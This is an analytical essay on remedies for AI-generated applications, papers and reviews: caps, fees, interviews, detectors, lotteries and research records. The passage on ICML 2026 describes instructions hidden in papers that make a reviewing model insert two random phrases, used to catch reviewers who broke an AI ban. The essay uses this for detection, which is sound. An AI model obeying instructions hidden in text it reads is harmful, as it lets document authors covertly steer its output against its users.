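
However, only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024. If each of them had submitted ten and everyone else one, the cap would have reduced total applications by less than 5%. The real reduction could easily be smaller, since many other researchers submit more than one. This helps explain why NIH still had a record number of applications under review in 2026.

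A stricter rule would reduce the number of applications more but would also meet more resistance. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the European Union, relies on 91 review panels. According to *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding* (Leptin, 2026), the system worked well with 50–150 proposals per panel, but some panels now had more than 250. The ERC already temporarily barred some unsuccessful applicants from reapplying, and on 16 April it announced that it would extend each of these bans by a year.

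More than 1,000 researchers signed an open letter against the change within three days of its publication, according to Times Higher Education's *More than 1,000 scientists urge ERC to reverse resubmission rule* (2026). They argued that many ERC-funded breakthroughs had followed earlier rejections, and that longer bans would encourage safe proposals and hurt early-career researchers. They suggested that the ERC ask for two-page outlines first and invite only some applicants to write a full proposal. On 29 April the ERC (2026) kept the existing rules for its main grants and applied wider restrictions only to Synergy Grants, which fund teams.

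Unlike a cap, a ban on reapplying makes applying riskier for applicants with weak proposals than for those with strong ones, as Spence's argument requires. But this depends on reviewers being able to tell weak proposals from strong ones. If luck largely determines which good proposals score well, the ban mostly punishes applicants for bad luck, and a year's delay matters more to someone on a short contract than to a professor.

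Per-author caps also don't limit how many authors submit. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, set a limit of five papers per author for 2027. It had received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200–1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list shows 1,665. The total might have been higher without the limit, but it still roughly doubled.

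### Fees in money and in labour

An application fee would discourage mass applications. At $5 per application, someone who used a tool to send 1,000 would pay $5,000, while a careful applicant who sent ten would pay $50. Even $50 is a lot for someone out of work, so a fee would partly select for wealth. It could also give employers a reason to advertise jobs they don't intend to fill.

Some conferences now require reviewing work instead of a fee. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) applies to the main conferences in language technology, which received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026. Since October, each paper has needed a qualified person who will help with reviewing. One person can support at most two papers and may have to write up to ten reviews. Papers without such a person enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity.

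This rule limits the total, because the number of reviews can't outgrow the number of reviewers, but it makes submitting harder for newcomers. About 38% of the May submissions came from authors with no available publication record, and most of the authors who provided no reviewer were submitting only one paper. ACL Rolling Review refused to allow newcomers one submission without a reviewer because those single papers had already overloaded its reviewers. An outsider can ask an established researcher to vouch for the paper and do the reviewing, which is easier for people with good connections. The computer vision conference CVPR lets each author submit one paper without a qualified reviewer on the team.

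Requiring authors to review papers when they submit their own also works only if they do the reviewing themselves. If they hand their reviews to a model, the requirement takes them almost no effort, and the conference has AI on both ends again.

### Interviews, tests and videos

A person who can answer questions about a text probably understands it, whoever wrote it. In *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026), the editors of TMLR, a machine learning journal, announced that from January 2027 some authors will have to be interviewed before their paper can go to reviewers.

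An informal trial in August 2026 showed why they might want this. Nihar Shah, one of the editors, invited authors to discuss ten papers that the journal was about to reject without review. According to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report, one author withdrew, one was too busy and one missed the appointment. Shah discussed the other seven papers with their authors, and in three cases they couldn't answer basic questions about, for example, the problem they had studied or the notation they had used. TMLR says that most authors could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work.

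Shah chose papers that were already heading for rejection, so the failure rate among all authors is probably lower. He also had no comparison group. Authors who wrote their own papers might also struggle with some technical questions, especially about parts a colleague had done.

The journal will use an automated interviewer called greCAPTCHA, because its editors could not talk to everyone. *greCAPTCHA* (2026) tested the system by asking each participant about a paper of their own and an unfamiliar one, from either their own field or a distant one. Specialists can often answer questions about a stranger's paper, and if they did as well on those papers as on their own, the interview would be testing expertise instead of authorship. The study recommends more questions and a longer time limit in real use, since a few questions give an unreliable result.

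STOC requires each submission to include a 20–30 minute video in which an author appears and explains the work, and it doesn't allow an AI-generated presenter. Watching all 1,665 videos once would take between 555 and 833 hours, or about six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

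That rule could exclude a correct and important proof because nobody on the team can explain it. STOC accepts that risk partly because the conference is also a meeting place, where a talk by someone who can't answer questions is of little use. A journal whose main purpose is to record correct results would have less reason to. The rule also puts authors who speak English poorly or present badly at a disadvantage, even if they wrote every line themselves.

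Employers can set a supervised test instead, for example by giving an accountant 45 minutes to find the errors in a set of books. This is much closer to the job than writing a letter. But with 291 applications per hire, testing everyone would take about 218 hours of applicants' time. Employers therefore usually test only a shortlist, and if they choose it from letters, good applicants whose letters are rejected never take the test.

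AI interviewers remove the employer's side of this problem. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a person, an AI voice agent, or their choice of the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. AI-led interviews resulted in 12% more job offers, and 17% more applicants were still in the job after a month. This is strong evidence that a model can gather useful information by asking questions, but it doesn't show what happens when applicants also use a model to answer them.

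Automated interviews could also shift more work onto applicants. An employer that pays staff to interview people has a reason to be selective, but one that uses software can interview everyone and ignore most of the results. Applicants would then spend an hour on each job instead of a minute on a letter.

### Bans and the problem of false alarms

A ban is only as good as the organiser's ability to find the people who break it. Even an accurate detector can accuse many innocent people if few people break the rule. Take 1,000 texts, of which 10% break the rule, and a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 90 guilty texts and 900 × 0.02 = 18 innocent ones. So 18 of the 108 flagged texts, or one in six, are innocent. The share depends heavily on how common cheating is:

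| Texts that break the rule | Guilty texts flagged | Innocent texts flagged | Innocent share of flagged texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 20 | 69% |
| 10% | 90 | 18 | 17% |
| 30% | 270 | 14 | 5% |

The machine learning conference ICML avoided most of this problem in 2026 by hiding instructions in each paper instead of using an ordinary detector. It had banned some reviewers from using AI and let others use it for limited purposes. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) describes how the hidden instructions told a model to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person would almost never use both by chance. Someone then checked every flagged review by hand.

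The test flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. The organisers rejected 497 papers because the author reviewing on each paper's behalf had broken the rule. Kim and colleagues report that the chance of even one false alarm among the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban was about 1 in 10,000. A detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1% could have wrongly flagged about 50 of those reviews.

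But the test probably missed most violations. It flagged 1.5% of the reviews under the ban, while 22.5% of those reviewers admitted in an anonymous survey that they had used a model. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because one counts reviews and the other people, and the survey was voluntary and excluded reviewers already caught, but the gap is large. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the test may have found only the most careless reviewers. Even under looser rules that allowed AI for limited purposes, 36.5% of reviewers reported at least one prohibited use.

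The penalty also affected people who hadn't broken any rule. Co-authors lost their chance of publication because of one person's review, and other papers needed new reviewers. ICML made one part of the system fairer by requiring authors who wanted AI-free reviews to be willing to review without AI themselves.

### The NeurIPS dispute

NeurIPS used a detector on the authors' side. The rules for its 2026 position papers required authors to write the text themselves and limited AI to copy-editing and similar small changes. The organisers had Pangram's software check each paper in passages of about 100 words, and based their decisions on the share it flagged:

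- They rejected 77 papers with at least 90% of their passages flagged.
- They rejected 79 with at least 80% flagged and some other reason for suspicion, such as another rejected paper by the same author.
- They rejected 22 with at least 50% flagged whose authors had denied using AI or had made no declaration.

These add up to 178 rejections, or 18.4% of submissions. Another 123 papers, with 80–90% flagged, could stay if their authors provided a version history showing that AI had added no new substance.

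NeurIPS tested the software on 159 papers from 2022, before ChatGPT, and it did not flag half or more of the text in any of them. With so small a sample, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%. If 30% of the 969 submissions broke the rule, a 2% rate would mean that about 14 of the rest were wrongly flagged, while the 0.1% rate from audits of the software would mean fewer than one. Most rejections used stricter thresholds, which should reduce the number further.

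The disagreement is mainly about people who write their own text and have a model edit it. Times Higher Education reported that Geraint Rees of University College London told a webinar that attempts to detect AI "produce a huge number of false positives." Kim and colleagues cite a study of five detectors and 50,156 reviews, in which Saha and colleagues found that detectors often classed human reviews as machine-written after a model had polished them. The papers from 2022 can't be used to test for this error, because no language model had edited them.

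NeurIPS did run a smaller test, in which GPT-5.5 edited ten human-written passages in various ways. The software flagged none of the permitted edits, but even if it wrongly flagged a quarter of such passages, it would still have a 6% chance of flagging none of the ten. A paper would be rejected only if most of its passages were flagged, so the authors most at risk are those whose permitted edits regularly resemble AI text.

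The organisers argue that authors should bear the burden of proof, because reviewers can't tell careful AI use from careless use. This is reasonable if authors know in advance that they must keep their drafts. It is harder on someone who learns of the requirement after submitting and has kept only the final file.

Other organisations disagree about whether bans are worthwhile. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, prohibited AI-generated text in 2026. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) announced that authors may now use it if they disclose it and take full responsibility. A disclosure rule is easier to follow than a ban, but it may penalise honest authors if readers or evaluator models mark down text they know to be AI-assisted.

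NIH took the opposite approach and refuses applications that AI has substantially developed. If it discovers a violation after making an award, the penalties include withholding future awards and ending the grant (Federal Register, 2025). Severe penalties may deter people even if NIH rarely detects violations, but they also make a false accusation much more damaging.

### Forms, lotteries and research records

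If prose no longer helps a receiver choose, the receiver can use less of it. An employer hiring an accountant can use a form to ask for her licence number, available start date and the accounting software she knows, all of which it can check or compare. Rafi and colleagues' LAAC system similarly replaces the message with a structured record. A form helps only if its questions have checkable answers. TMLR will also ask every author for one or two sentences on how the paper fits into their broader research, but a model can write those as easily as a cover letter.

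Funders can also draw lots among proposals that are good enough. From 2017 the Volkswagen Foundation, a large private funder in Germany, did this in a programme for daring research ideas. Reviewers removed the weaker proposals and chose the strongest for half of the money. The foundation then drew the other winners at random from the remaining proposals (Research Professional News, *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery*). The research-assessment initiative DORA (2025) reports that the programme, which ran from 2013 to 2020/21, received more than 5,000 applications and made 183 grants.

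The loss from drawing lots depends on how informative the scores are. If a funder can support a quarter of the proposals above its threshold, and scores and true quality both follow a bell curve, then choosing by score improves the average quality of funded projects by about

1.27 × correlation between score and true quality

in standard deviations. (The top quarter of scores lies 1.27 standard deviations above the average.) With a correlation of 0.5, the funder gives up 0.64 standard deviations by drawing lots, which is a lot. With a correlation of 0.1, it gives up only 0.13.

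AI-assisted writing may be pushing funders towards the second case. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* argues that scores for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships are now so closely bunched that the results resemble a lottery, and that funders might as well run an actual one. Bunching alone doesn't prove that the ranking is meaningless, because small differences in score can still be accurate, but it makes each reviewer's mistakes more likely to change who gets funded.

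Nature's *When the best decision is no decision* (2026) describes a new wave of funders using lotteries to break ties. *The experimental research funders handbook* includes trials in Switzerland, Austria and New Zealand. Times Higher Education reports that funders who spoke to researchers about the idea were less enthusiastic. One said a lottery saved little time, and another said it took longer because reviewers had to identify every proposal that would embarrass the funder if it won.

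Munger points out in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions* that a lottery also rewards people who enter often. If each entry has a 10% chance, someone with six entries has a 47% chance of at least one win. A threshold doesn't prevent this if a model can write six proposals that pass it, so a lottery needs a limit on entries per person.

Some funders could hold the draw before anyone writes a proposal. According to CoARA's *Assessment lotteries*, the main benefit is that the losers are spared the work of applying. That benefit is smaller when a model does most of the writing, but an early draw also reduces the number of proposals reviewers have to read. The disadvantage is that an excellent idea is no more likely than a poor one to reach the reviewers.

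Rees and Wilsdon proposed in 2026 that funders give more weight to the researcher and less to the proposal. According to Times Higher Education, they want funders to look at the lead scientist, the team and their past and current research. AI would build a profile of each applicant's publications, collaborations, methods and career, and help shortlist those whose records match their claims.

A record that took ten years to build is harder to fake than a proposal, and much of it can be checked. But someone who has just finished a doctorate may have little to show, and researchers who won grants early have had more money to build a record. RoRI reports that Rees and Wilsdon themselves warn against concentrating money on those who have already succeeded. Rees has also said that funders should judge records according to career stage. That would help younger researchers, but it would do less for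 people who have changed fields or taken years away from research.

Records may also become less informative as AI makes papers easier to produce. The editors of TMLR believe that a single paper is already worth less than it was. A funder that counted recent papers could still end up rewarding heavy AI use, and could be using a model to profile publications that other models had largely written.

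### Accuracy, newcomers and evasion

None of these organisations has tested the remedies against one another, so the ratings in this table are rough judgments.

| | Accuracy | Fairness to newcomers | Difficulty of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limits and tokens** | Good for interest, weaker for quality | Good, unless entry requires an established reviewer | High if the organiser verifies identities |
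| **Interviews and supervised tests** | Good for ability and understanding | Good, but harder for people who speak less fluently | High in person, lower online |
| **Bans and detection** | Can identify AI use, but not poor work | Mixed, since newcomers may not know to keep drafts | Low |
| **Lotteries above a threshold** | Only as good as the threshold | Very good | High if entries are limited |
| **Research records** | Fairly good for established people | Poor | Moderate |

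Bans on AI-generated text look like the weakest option, because a text can be excellent or worthless whether a person or an AI wrote it. They make the most sense where the purpose is to get a person's own work, as with a review meant to give an independent expert's opinion.

The other approaches work better in combination. UKRI, the British research funder, began introducing eight measures in October 2026, including limits on applications where it expects high demand, interviews for higher-risk awards, and more review of applications by other applicants. It will also compare what AI would have concluded about past applications with the actual decisions. A close match would show that AI can reproduce those decisions, but it would not show that they were right.

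An employer could also combine these measures. Of 291 applicants for an accounting job, perhaps 30 have used a token on it, and 24 of those hold a valid licence. Giving only these 24 a 45-minute supervised test would take 18 hours of applicants' time, compared with 218 hours for testing all 291, and nobody would need to write or score a cover letter. The employer would still miss a better accountant who would gladly have taken the job but had used her token on another one.
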